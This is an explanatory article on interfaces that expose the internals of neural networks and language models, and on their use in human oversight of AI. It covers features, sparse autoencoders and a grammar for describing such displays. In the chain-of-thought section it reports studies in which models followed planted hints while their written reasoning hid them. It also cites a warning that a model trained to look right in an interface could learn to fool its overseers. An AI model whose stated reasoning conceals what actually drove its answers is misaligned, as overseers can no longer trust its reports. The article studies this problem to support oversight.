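# Designing interfaces to the internals of neural networks, and their use in human oversight of AI

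## What these interfaces show and who uses them

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its developers choose the training procedure, but training sets the numbers used in those steps, and nobody can tell how the program reaches its answers just by reading those numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by measuring what happens between input and output. The designer of an interface to the network's internals decides which measurements a person sees, in what form, and what the person can do with them. These interfaces range from research tools with diagrams of hundreds of linked parts to small panels beside a chat window that show what the chatbot has inferred about its user.

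### One sentence through a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin".

A language model first cuts such a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they cut. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a browser tool for looking inside such models. Each token becomes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it in two steps:

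h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the list that enters the layer and h″ the list that leaves it (the formula omits a rescaling step). Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text. This is how the position of the word "is" can come to hold something about Dallas. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form as

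MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the list into a much longer one, the function σ applies the same simple nonlinear rule to each entry, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Its value on a given input is its activation, though researchers also use "activation" for any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes along the way. The entries of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

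After the last layer, a final step converts the list at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The model takes its next token from the probabilities at the last position. To write a second token, it appends the first to the text and runs again. A chat window hides these steps and shows the reply as one block of finished text. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on these ideas for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who were confused that the model computes a prediction at every position of the input and not only at the end.

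The model's answer alone does not show whether it works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity associated with Texas and replaced it with the activity for California, which they had identified from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model does use the intermediate step, although the researchers also saw signs of a shortcut running alongside it. The basic reason for looking inside a model is that such steps can be missing from the text, as "Texas" is from both the question and the answer here.

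### From neurons to features

Many neurons don't fit a single label, which is a problem for the obvious design of displaying each neuron with a label next to it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, mostly found meaningful neurons in the image classifier GoogLeNet, but also some that responded to a mixture such as cats and cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one neuron in another image classifier, ResNet50, that responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded strongly to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models have the same problem. *NeuronScope* (2026) broke down what activates one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found several well-separated clusters of meaning.

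Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a fairly strict definition, which requires that two distinct concepts both activate the neuron strongly and that interfering with the neuron affects behaviour connected with both. The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions cannot give each concept its own neuron, but it can store them as slightly overlapping directions. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

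If concepts lie along directions, researchers can look for those directions. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually a direction, that stands for something a person can recognise. If φ is the direction and h is the list of activations, multiplying them entry by entry and summing gives φᵀh, which measures how strongly the feature is present. Adding a multiple of φ to h should push the model's behaviour the corresponding way. A single neuron is the special case in which φ points along one axis. Several methods search for features automatically. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The Texas activity in the Dallas example was a group of features from a set of 30 million, which a related method had learned. Even with that many features, Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight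 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Researchers may have given up on neurons too early, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the Dallas question and traced the answer to 257 neurons. They picked out by hand 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in a different model. For five of the six groups, turning the activations up or down changed the model's top answer.

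Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used a program to search for neurons that recur together across ten million prompts. One group of six, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers involved, makes Llama-3.1-8B follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 texts ending in "an", switching off those six neurons changed the probability of the model's original first choice by an average of 0.42, from a starting average of 0.57. The probability changed by only 0.08 when they switched off all the other neurons in those layers except four general-purpose ones, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

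That result is unusually clean. When Shilov and colleagues tested groups of this kind on new prompts, the groups explained even part of the computation for only 10.3% of the prompts. Neurons are still a serious candidate for what to display, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set of them for one answer is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### What counts as an interface to internals

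An interface to internals is any display or control that gives a person access to a network's weights or activations, or to something computed from them. PatchLens, for example, is both a display and a control. It shows a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer, and each cell lists the tokens closest to the model's state at that point. A user can also drag a cell from one sentence onto another. Dragging one layer 20 cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

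This definition leaves out chain of thought, the reasoning that many chatbots write down before or beside an answer. The model produces this reasoning token by token, like the rest of its output. Although it looks like a view of the inside, it may or may not match the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment that biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards certain answers by reordering multiple-choice options. The models often chose the favoured option, and their written reasoning never mentioned the reordering.

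Those models are old, but the gap persists in later ones that produce long reasoning before they answer. When these models rely on a hint, they mention it less than 20% of the time, according to research that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. The model's private thinking and its visible answer diverged over the hint in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

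The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the method of measurement. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the written reasoning as faithful to the real influences on the answer, while another method put the figure at 82.6%. By either measure, a substantial share was not rated faithful. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models sometimes answered "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". Written reasoning is still worth reading, but it is a different kind of evidence from what these interfaces show.

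Explanations built only from inputs and outputs also fall outside the definition. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, can estimate how much each part of an input influenced a prediction without access to the model's internals. For the Dallas sentence, such a method could mark "Dallas" and "capital" as important, but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the sentence. People call these methods black-box tools, and those that read the internals white-box tools. Black-box tools are fast, need little computation and work at scale. Barez and colleagues regard white-box tools as a complement to them, worth the extra effort when the question is how a model arrived at an output.

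### Four users and their questions

Most existing tools were made for researchers, who typically want to know things like whether a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas really identifies Texas before answering Austin. They want to see as much of the model's internals as possible and to change them, and they will put up with tools that are hard to use. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface takes some time to master.

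An auditor checks somebody else's system for bias or danger. If a company uses a model to screen job applications, for example, an auditor might check whether an applicant's name affects the score, whatever reason the model gives. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, imagine a case in which the model cites limited leadership potential but the score depends on a career gap or the prestige of a university. They also warn that a model can represent an applicant's gender internally without the recommendation depending on it. An auditor therefore needs some way to change the suspect feature and see whether the score changes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, expect auditors with this kind of access to be much better at finding rare,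 high-stakes errors than auditors who can only test behaviour. They base this on plausibility and cite no trial.

The operator runs a deployed system and needs to know whether something is going wrong and whether to step in. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that tools could monitor a model continuously and flag incidents, including those that developers are legally required to report. An operator has little time per case and presumably wants a reliable alarm more than a diagram.

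Ordinary users ask what a chatbot has assumed about them and how far to trust its answers. Huang and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool for someone who wonders why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. The tool traces these suggestions to a chronic illness that the model inferred from one symptom the user mentioned once in passing. TalkTuner, an existing system, lets users see and change a chatbot's internal estimates of their demographic attributes. But Huang and colleagues interpret the research as showing that most lay users would rather have a signal of the model's confidence than an understanding of its internals.

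Of the 11 existing interfaces that Huang and colleagues classify, only three serve lay users, and auditors and safety researchers benefit most. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) describe an "accessibility gap" that limits such tools to specialists. Lack of curiosity doesn't seem to be the reason, since *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which runs the small model GPT-2 in a web browser to teach how such models work, reports more than 490,000 users.

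The philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' workshop illustrate the obstacles better. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the standard way to show results of this kind. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several of those layers, although the model ultimately produced a different continuation. An auditor would want to find this kind of result, but the student could not see how to draw a firm conclusion from it about the model in general.

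### An old complaint and an open claim

In 2018, Olah and colleagues blamed "impoverished interfaces" on gaps in two research fields. In their view, machine-learning researchers were developing powerful methods for analysing neural networks, but studied each one in isolation and neglected making it usable. Researchers in human-computer interaction were building rich interfaces to the networks, but had not engaged deeply with those methods. Olah and colleagues' example of an impoverished interface was the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced a classification. It shows one class at a time and gives users no way to ask further questions.

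Seven years later, Sharkey and colleagues still counted interaction with model internals among the field's open problems. Section 3.7 of their survey is short and mostly describes what might be possible, such as a dashboard that shows in real time which features are influencing a chatbot's answers and warns the user when a safety-relevant one becomes active. The two communities seem to have begun combining their work since then, as in TalkTuner and PatchLens, but judging by Huang and colleagues' count, this is still uncommon.

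The 2018 article concluded that if researchers could build powerful and trustworthy interfaces, interpretability promised to help enable "meaningful human oversight" and build AI systems that are fair, safe and aligned with what people want. Many people in the field work on that assumption, but Barez and colleagues call the step from understanding a model to making it safer "largely untested". Some early evidence is discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of model behaviour against experiments that changed the input, and found that interpretability tools brought no improvement. A rerun on a model with its written reasoning switched on gave the same result.

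Sharkey and colleagues also observe that interpretability research had so far produced few tools that anyone uses to make leading systems safer. They ask researchers to compare any such tool with alternatives that don't use interpretability. This standard is hard to meet because an auditor may find a display of features fascinating and still catch no more faults with it than with a well-chosen set of test questions.

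## Describing an interface with a grammar

To compare two displays of a network's internals, a designer has to describe both in the same terms, and chart names are too vague for this. *Visualizing Large Language Models* (Braşoveanu, Scharl and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing tools by topic and chart type. Its tables list "text heatmaps" beside both work on legal inference and Anthropic's study of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. A text heatmap is a passage with some words shaded more strongly than others. The shading could represent the activation of one feature, an attribution, or something unrelated to the model's internals.

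A grammar here is a set of slots and the things that can fill each one. Leland Wilkinson popularised this way of describing charts in 1999 with *The Grammar of Graphics*, which describes a chart by the rules that map attributes of the data to position, size, colour and shape (*A Grammar of Hypotheses for Visualization, Data, and Analysis*, 2022). *Vega-Lite* (Satyanarayan, Moritz and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to interactive charts, and a year later Satyanarayan helped Olah and others write a grammar for interfaces to neural networks.

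### The grammar of 2018

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interface is a union of elements. Each element displays one type of content, such as activations or attributions, in one style of presentation, such as a heatmap. The content lies on a substrate, which consists of one or more layers of the network and a way of dividing them into units (the article calls these "atoms"). Operations can change the content, for instance by filtering it or by projecting it onto another substrate. As tuples:

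interface = {element₁, element₂, …}

element = (content, presentation, substrate, operations)

substrate = (layers, units)

Olah and colleagues preferred to draw the grammar as a grid of layers and units, with the content on top as points and connections. Their examples come from the image classifier GoogLeNet, whose hidden layers each produce a block of activations with three axes. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, a detector that the network runs at every position. The designer's unit can be a position, a channel, a single neuron, or a computed group that mixes positions and channels.

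The simplest interface in the article is the semantic dictionary. Its content is the activations of a hidden layer, its units are neurons, and an operation sorts the neurons by activation. The presentation is feature visualisation, in which a program generates an image that strongly activates a given neuron. A viewer sees something like a picture of a floppy ear instead of the neuron's index number.

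The slots are useful because a designer can change one and keep the others. If the designer replaces the pictures with a bar chart of numbered neurons, the content stays the same, but a person can no longer understand most of it. Replacing the activations with attributions keeps the pictures but uses them to show what contributed to the network's answer instead of what the network detected.

### One figure taken apart

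The article's opening figure lets a reader compare two possible classifications of one image. It works in three steps, all on a hidden layer called mixed4d.

The first step divides the layer into channels and draws each channel by feature visualisation. The second step filters the channels by their attribution to the two classes, so that the viewer sees only the detectors that matter for the comparison. Olah and colleagues estimate the attribution of a neuron as

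a × ∂y/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and y the output for the class. The derivative is the rate at which y rises when a rises. A channel has one neuron at every position, so its attribution is the sum over all positions. In the third step, the viewer moves the pointer over a channel and gets a heatmap of where in the image that channel was active.

In the grammar, this comes out as two linked elements:

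element₁ = (attribution to two classes, feature visualisation, mixed4d by channel, keep the relevant channels)

element₂ = (activations, heatmap, mixed4d by position within one channel, appear on hover)

Writing the figure out this way makes it easier to see a weakness: the filter uses attributions, but the heatmap shows activations. Summing over positions discards the information about where a detector mattered, and the heatmap doesn't restore it, because it only shows where the detector was active. A floppy-ear detector could be active at two places in a photograph while only one of them contributed much to "Labrador retriever". Someone who takes both bright areas as reasons for the classification would be mistaking activations for attributions.

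The parse also shows that the grammar is fairly loose. The article's first step includes only channels and their pictures, and the second adds attribution as a filter, so another reader could reasonably list different content for the first element. Hovering is a user action, but it fits only under "operations", alongside purely mathematical steps such as filtering.

### What the 2018 article planned to add

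Olah and colleagues expected the list of building blocks to grow and proposed several additions, including training examples as a substrate. Koh and Liang had already estimated how much individual training examples influence a classifier's output. Treating the examples as a substrate suggests two more interfaces based on the same method. One would show which examples did most to make the floppy-ear detectors activate on a given photograph, and the other would show which did most to make those detectors count in favour of "Labrador retriever".

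Olah and colleagues also proposed adding the network's weights to the grammar, which would allow interfaces that change a network. A person could give feedback on how a model reached its decision, and training could adjust the weights in response. This might catch discrimination that is hard to spot in the decisions alone, but they warned that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it.

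The article also proposes comparing several models, or one model at several stages of training. This requires matching units, since neuron 50 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 50 in another. The article notes that an attribution can depend on the path used to calculate it, and suggests that an interface could show how much. This is an early version of a slot for uncertainty, although the article never adds one to the grammar.

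### What later tools require

A grammar has to describe the substrate in more detail for language models. A position in GoogLeNet is a place in the image, but in a language model it is a token in a text that gets longer as the model writes. An interface that refers to "layer 20" therefore has to specify the token as well.

It may also have to specify the component, such as the attention step or one of the parallel attention heads within it. No list of components will stay complete for long. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. According to *MoEXViz* (2026), which presents a tool for such models, visualisers such as BertViz and Transformer Explainer cannot show this routing because they model only dense layers, where the path doesn't depend on the input. It seems better, then, not to restrict this slot to a fixed list of components.

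The grammar needs a separate slot for interventions. The operations in the 2018 grammar change only what appears on the screen, whereas dragging a cell in PatchLens changes the network's computation. Huang and colleagues distinguish three modes of interaction. Inspecting means reading the internals without altering them, editing means making a targeted change to activations or weights, and steering means pushing the model's behaviour by an adjustable amount. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a good reason to separate reading the internals from changing them: observation produces hypotheses about which signals matter, and intervention tests them. A description of an interface should state which kind of evidence its user gets.

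Text is a more awkward presentation, because *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues against reducing detectors to words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that respond to ears with different droopiness and surroundings, and a single label would hide these differences. The article favors showing examples in the model's own medium, such as images for an image classifier and audio clips for a model of sound. By that reasoning, the natural symbol for a unit in a language model is a text excerpt that activates it. A sentence describing the unit is still a translation and loses detail as a label does. The grammar should therefore separate excerpts from descriptions, even though both are text.

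Huang and colleagues add another slot, the referent, which is what the internals supposedly represent. They list concepts, computations, information about the user, and behaviours. Viewers interpret a picture of a floppy ear for themselves, but if a panel labels a direction "age of the user", that label is a claim that could be false. Auditing the panel would be hard without writing that claim down separately from the numbers behind it.

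Every one of these tools also loses information between the network and the screen, through filtering, grouping or a learned set of features that misses part of the activation. The description should include that loss. It should also include the user and the question, because the same grid can answer a researcher's question and leave a philosophy student without a firm conclusion. The 2018 article discusses the user and the question as the goals of an interface but leaves them out of the grammar. *A Grammar of Hypotheses for Visualization, Data, and Analysis* offers a precedent for including them, since it puts the analyst's hypothesis into a grammar.

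Combining the plans of 2018 with these later needs gives:

interface = (user, question, elements)

element = (content, referent, presentation, substrate, operations, interventions, loss)

substrate = (models or training stages, layers, components, token positions, units), or training examples, or weights

### Five tools in the extended grammar

The table applies the grammar to five kinds of interface. PatchLens uses a logit lens grid, and *ConceptViz* (2025) is a feature dashboard for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph for the Dallas sentence, and TalkTuner is the chatbot dashboard. The last column covers the natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from that text.

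| Slot | Logit lens grid | Feature dashboard | Attribution graph | Chatbot dashboard | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and question | Researcher or student: what is the model leaning towards at this layer? | Researcher: what does this feature respond to? | Researcher: which steps led to this output? | Chatbot user: what has the model assumed about me? | Auditor: what is in this activation that the model hasn't written? |
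| Content | Scores for tokens in the vocabulary | Activations of a feature on many texts | Active features and their estimated effects | Estimates of the user's attributes | A description of an activation |
| Referent | Candidate next words | A concept | A computation | Information about the user | Whatever the description mentions |
| Substrate and units | Every layer at every token position | Activations, divided into learned features | Features across layers and positions, for one input | Activations, along one direction per attribute | One whole activation |
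| Presentation | Grid of tokens | Excerpts, labels and charts | Diagram of nodes and links | Panel beside the chat | Prose |
| Operations | Keep the highest-scoring tokens | Search and sort | Remove weak nodes and links | Convert activations into estimates | None |
| Interventions | None in the basic grid; PatchLens adds patching | Steering | Editing features in tools such as Circuit Tracer | Changing an attribute | None when the user only reads |
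| Loss | Anything that no single token expresses | Whatever the learned features miss | Removed parts and whatever the features miss | Attributes that nobody chose to measure | Anything the text omits or invents |

All five fit, though the original grammar would have left out a lot. It cannot represent the token positions of the grid, or the control that lets a TalkTuner user correct the chatbot's estimate. It would describe the natural language autoencoder as little more than "activation, shown as text".

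The bottom row matters most for oversight, but a user usually can't fill it in. A designer knows that TalkTuner reads only certain attributes, but an ordinary user might take a missing health estimate to mean that the model has inferred nothing about health. The natural language autoencoder has an advantage here, because the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one measures part of the loss. That distance applies to the description as a whole and doesn't show whether each sentence is accurate. Huang and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can produce descriptions that the model's computation doesn't support.

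The table also leaves out time. *ConceptViz* takes users through identifying a feature, interpreting it and then validating the interpretation, in that order, because the last step tests the one before it. A parse into simultaneous elements doesn't capture this order. Charts again provide a model for displays that change during a conversation or during training. *Animated Vega-Lite* (2023) treats time as one more channel beside position and colour, so that a field in the data determines the frames of an animation. An interface grammar could treat the training step or the turn of a conversation the same way. The order of a user's work is harder to add, because it depends on what the user finds.

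### Taxonomies of visual tools

Visualisation researchers have mostly sorted tools into categories without breaking them into parts. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) classifies 38 works, including *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, using six questions (why, who, what, how, when and where). In its fictional example, model developers (who) plot the neuron activations of an image network (what) as a two-dimensional map (how) after training (when) to interpret what the network has learned (why) for an urban planning problem (where).

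This covers the user and the purpose, which the 2018 grammar lacks. But it can't express how the parts of a tool work together, for example when a filter on attributions decides which pictures appear. Its three groups of users are model developers, model users and non-experts, in descending order of knowledge about deep learning. An auditor could belong to any of them.

The design space of Huang and colleagues is the closest recent counterpart. It combines the three modes of interaction and the four referents with four targets (activations, components, circuits and weights) and five purposes (mechanistic understanding, sensemaking, decision support, auditing and control), giving 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations. They rule out steering with weights, which leaves 220.

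Eight of the 11 existing interfaces they classify work on activations, and none work on weights. Only TalkTuner deals with information about the user. Their four dimensions leave out visual form, so Neural Transparency and its successor, Multi-Turn Neural Transparency, receive identical entries despite differing substantially for users. The first predicts a custom chatbot's traits from the instructions its creator wrote, while the second keeps updating its display as the conversation goes on.

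Two other surveys from 2026 count what visualisation research has covered. In one, *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe each tool by where it takes information from a model. The seven possible sources, which they call "listeners", are input data, training configuration, model structure, learnable parameters, transient state (which includes activations), change over time, and output results. They coded 331 figures from 128 papers presented at the main visualisation conference between 2010 and 2024. Output results appear in 93.8% of the papers, and 69.5% aim to evaluate performance.

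Work on structure and transient states is rarer and has declined recently, even though it receives more citations per year than expected from its share of papers. Language models did much of the labeling, and their labels for the listeners reached an F1 score of 0.848 against human labels (1 would be perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate. The sample also omits places where much interpretability work appears, including company research pages and the journal *Distill*, which published the 2018 grammar. The results still support the old complaint about research on visual interfaces.

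*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) examines 184 systems from the same conference and records what users did to the machine-learning process after looking at the display. It separates actions that a paper reports from actions that a paper only envisions, and from cases with no action. The study focuses on developers who improve models, but the distinction also applies to oversight, because an interface may reveal a fault without giving its user a way to correct the model or stop it. The extended grammar would capture such an action only if it took place inside the tool.

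In a related scheme from the safety literature, *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues) organises nearly 70 works by stage of the language model workflow and connects each interpretation method with the safety improvement it informs.

### Describing, suggesting and ranking

We can judge a grammar of this kind by the three powers that Beaudouin-Lafon uses to judge models of interaction in *Designing Interaction, not Interfaces*. Descriptive power is the ability to describe a significant range of existing interfaces, generative power is the ability to help designers create new ones, and evaluative power is the ability to help them assess alternatives. Beaudouin-Lafon expects trade-offs among the three, with general models usually describing well but doing worse on the other two.

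The extended grammar describes the five tools, but that is a weak test, because a scheme with enough open slots will fit almost anything. A better test would be to have several people parse the same tools independently and see whether they agree. Xing and colleagues did this for their own categories and found 94.21% agreement between pairs of coders on 41 papers. Nobody seems to have reported agreement for the 2018 grammar, and the ambiguity in its main figure suggests that it would be lower.

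The grammar is better at suggesting new interfaces. Adding a single substrate produced the two interfaces for training examples, and the gaps among Huang and colleagues' 11 tools suggest others. For example, none of the tools combines circuits with information about the user. A display combining them could trace how a guess about a user's age changes the advice they receive. Most of the 220 combinations are presumably not worth building, though, and the grammar doesn't help identify the ones that are.

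*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says its grammar should help with evaluation by letting designers check whether an interface meets a particular goal. This works at a coarse level. If the goal is to find out where in an image a detector was active, an interface that shows only totals per channel will fail, and designers can see this from the parse before building it. But two dashboards that show the same feature in the same layout have identical parses, even if one labels the feature accurately and the other uses an invented label.

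Beaudouin-Lafon's model of interaction includes measures for comparing tools. One is the degree of indirection, the distance in space or time between a tool and the object it works on. Another is conformance, how closely the user's action resembles its effect. PatchLens does well on both, since a user moves part of the model's state by dragging it. But these measures only cover how a user operates a tool, so an interface could score perfectly and still misrepresent the model.

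Grammars of statistical graphics have come much closer to ranking. Satyanarayan and colleagues define a single chart as

unit = (data, transforms, mark-type, encodings)

A "unit" in Vega-Lite is a whole chart, unlike the units of a network display. In one example, the data is a table of weather records and the mark is a line. The horizontal axis shows the month, the vertical axis shows the average maximum temperature, and colour shows the city. Changing the mark to bars and assigning the fields differently gives a stacked bar chart of weather types from the same table. Other operators layer charts, place them side by side or repeat them.

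Vega-Lite also has a slot for user actions, which the 2018 grammar lacks. A selection in Vega-Lite consists of an event, the points it picks out, and a rule for what else belongs with those points. The hover in the mixed4d figure would then be a selection in which the event is pointer movement, the point is a channel, and the rule passes that channel's activations to the heatmap.

A compiler turns a Vega-Lite description into a working chart and fills in whatever the author omits. Common interactions take one or two lines, compared with tens in the earlier, lower-level language. However, Vega-Lite can express only some of the charts possible in that language. Because there are fewer choices, a program can systematically list and rank the possible charts, and the chart browser Voyager relies on Vega-Lite for this.

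A compiler for network interfaces looks feasible and would make it easy to enumerate designs, but ranking them would remain difficult for two reasons. First, the meaning of a feature is an estimate, whereas someone charting the weather knows that a column contains temperatures. If the estimate is wrong, no choice of chart can correct it. Second, chart designers can draw on decades of perception experiments, which show, for example, that people compare positions along a common scale more accurately than areas or shades. Designers of network interfaces have no comparable evidence on whether auditors find more faults in a network when they use a graph, a grid or a paragraph of text.

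Some designers would doubt that a ranking is desirable. *Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) proposes letting readers follow a token through the layers of a language model and annotate what they notice, as medieval readers wrote glosses in the margins of manuscripts. The project is still at the design stage and includes a "swatchbook" of ways to draw the layers, among them strata, constellations and translucent overlays. Benabdallah argues that there is no single correct way to see a model's intermediate operations and that the choice of representation shapes what a person can notice and question.

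This is a good argument against one ranking for all purposes, but it has less force once the user and the question are fixed. If an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name changed a score, some displays will lead to the right answer more often than others, and an experiment could measure the difference. Olah and colleagues had a similar standard in mind when they asked for interfaces that do not mislead, but their grammar has no way to describe the wrong conclusions a person draws.

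## Choosing the units to display

Of the choices in the extended grammar, the choice of unit most affects how much a person has to look at. One hidden layer of GoogLeNet has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, so a single photograph produces 103,488 activations. Nobody can take in that many numbers, so the designer has to group them, and every grouping loses some information.

### Positions, channels and computed groups

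The easiest groupings follow the layer's own axes. Grouping by position gives the viewer 196 units and shows where the network detected something, but it mixes together all the detectors at each position. Grouping by channel keeps the detectors separate but loses their locations, and the viewer then has 528 units to look at. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a person would need hours to work through the many channels that affect an output only slightly.

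The article's alternative is to let an algorithm find the groups. The designer first flattens the layer into a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

minimise ‖A − WH‖², with no negative entries in W or H

The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding the results. For k groups, W has 196 rows and k columns, and H has k rows and 528 columns. Each column of W is a heatmap of where one group is active, and the matching row of H shows how much each channel contributes to that group. Six groups need 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original. More importantly, the viewer has only six things to look at, each made up of a heatmap and a picture made by feature visualisation. In a photograph of a Labrador, several floppy-ear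 detectors might form one group that is active on the dog's head.

The rule against negative entries prevents groups from cancelling each other out. This suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative. The rule makes the approximation somewhat worse for a given number of groups, but Olah and colleagues found that it seemed to make the groups more independent and meaningful. They base this on their impression from using the groups and give no measurements.

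The number of groups is also a compromise. Omitting a detector that is active at only one or two positions adds little to the squared error, so the algorithm may drop it even if it determined the classification. An interface could at least show how much of A the groups fail to reproduce.

The designer must also decide which numbers go into the table. Suppose that three detectors have the following values for the class "Labrador retriever" (the numbers are invented):

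| Detector | Activation | Gradient | Attribution (activation × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Grass | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Factorising the activations summarises what the network detected, so it would produce groups for the grass and the ear. Factorising the gradients (the derivatives ∂y/∂a in the attribution formula) would produce a group for the tennis ball, which isn't in the photograph but would raise the score if it were. Factorising the attributions summarises what produced the present answer, so it would produce a group only for the ear. A viewer who sees a grass group without knowing that it came from the activations could easily conclude that the network relied on the grass.

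For the last two options, the designer has to treat positive and negative values separately or use a different kind of factorisation, because gradients and attributions can be negative.

Each image needs its own factorisation, so the third group in one image has no particular relation to the third group in another. This makes the method good for explaining one decision but poor for comparing thousands of them.

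### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder gets around this by learning one set of features from a large number of inputs and reusing it for every new one. It takes a list of activations h, calculates a strength f for each feature, and tries to rebuild h from the features alone:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_mφ_m + b_dec

Here φ₁ is the direction of the first feature, f₁ its strength on this input, and m the number of features, which is usually much larger than the number of entries in h. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

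‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that training could shrink the second term just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

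*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) studies a classifier that represents each token of a news article as 768 numbers. The sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features but allows only eight to be active for any token, so a designer can show eight items per token instead of 768 numbers.

However, nothing in the training objective measures meaning. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The second is included in the hope that a short description will also be meaningful, and two well-known faults arise when training makes the description shorter without making it more meaningful.

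### Splitting and absorption

A feature sometimes splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary (the researchers' term for the learned set of features). For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They consider this fairly harmless because both features are easy to find.

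Larger dictionaries also merge separate concepts into single features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can learn all nine combinations and describe the blue square with one feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. To look for such merging in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E".

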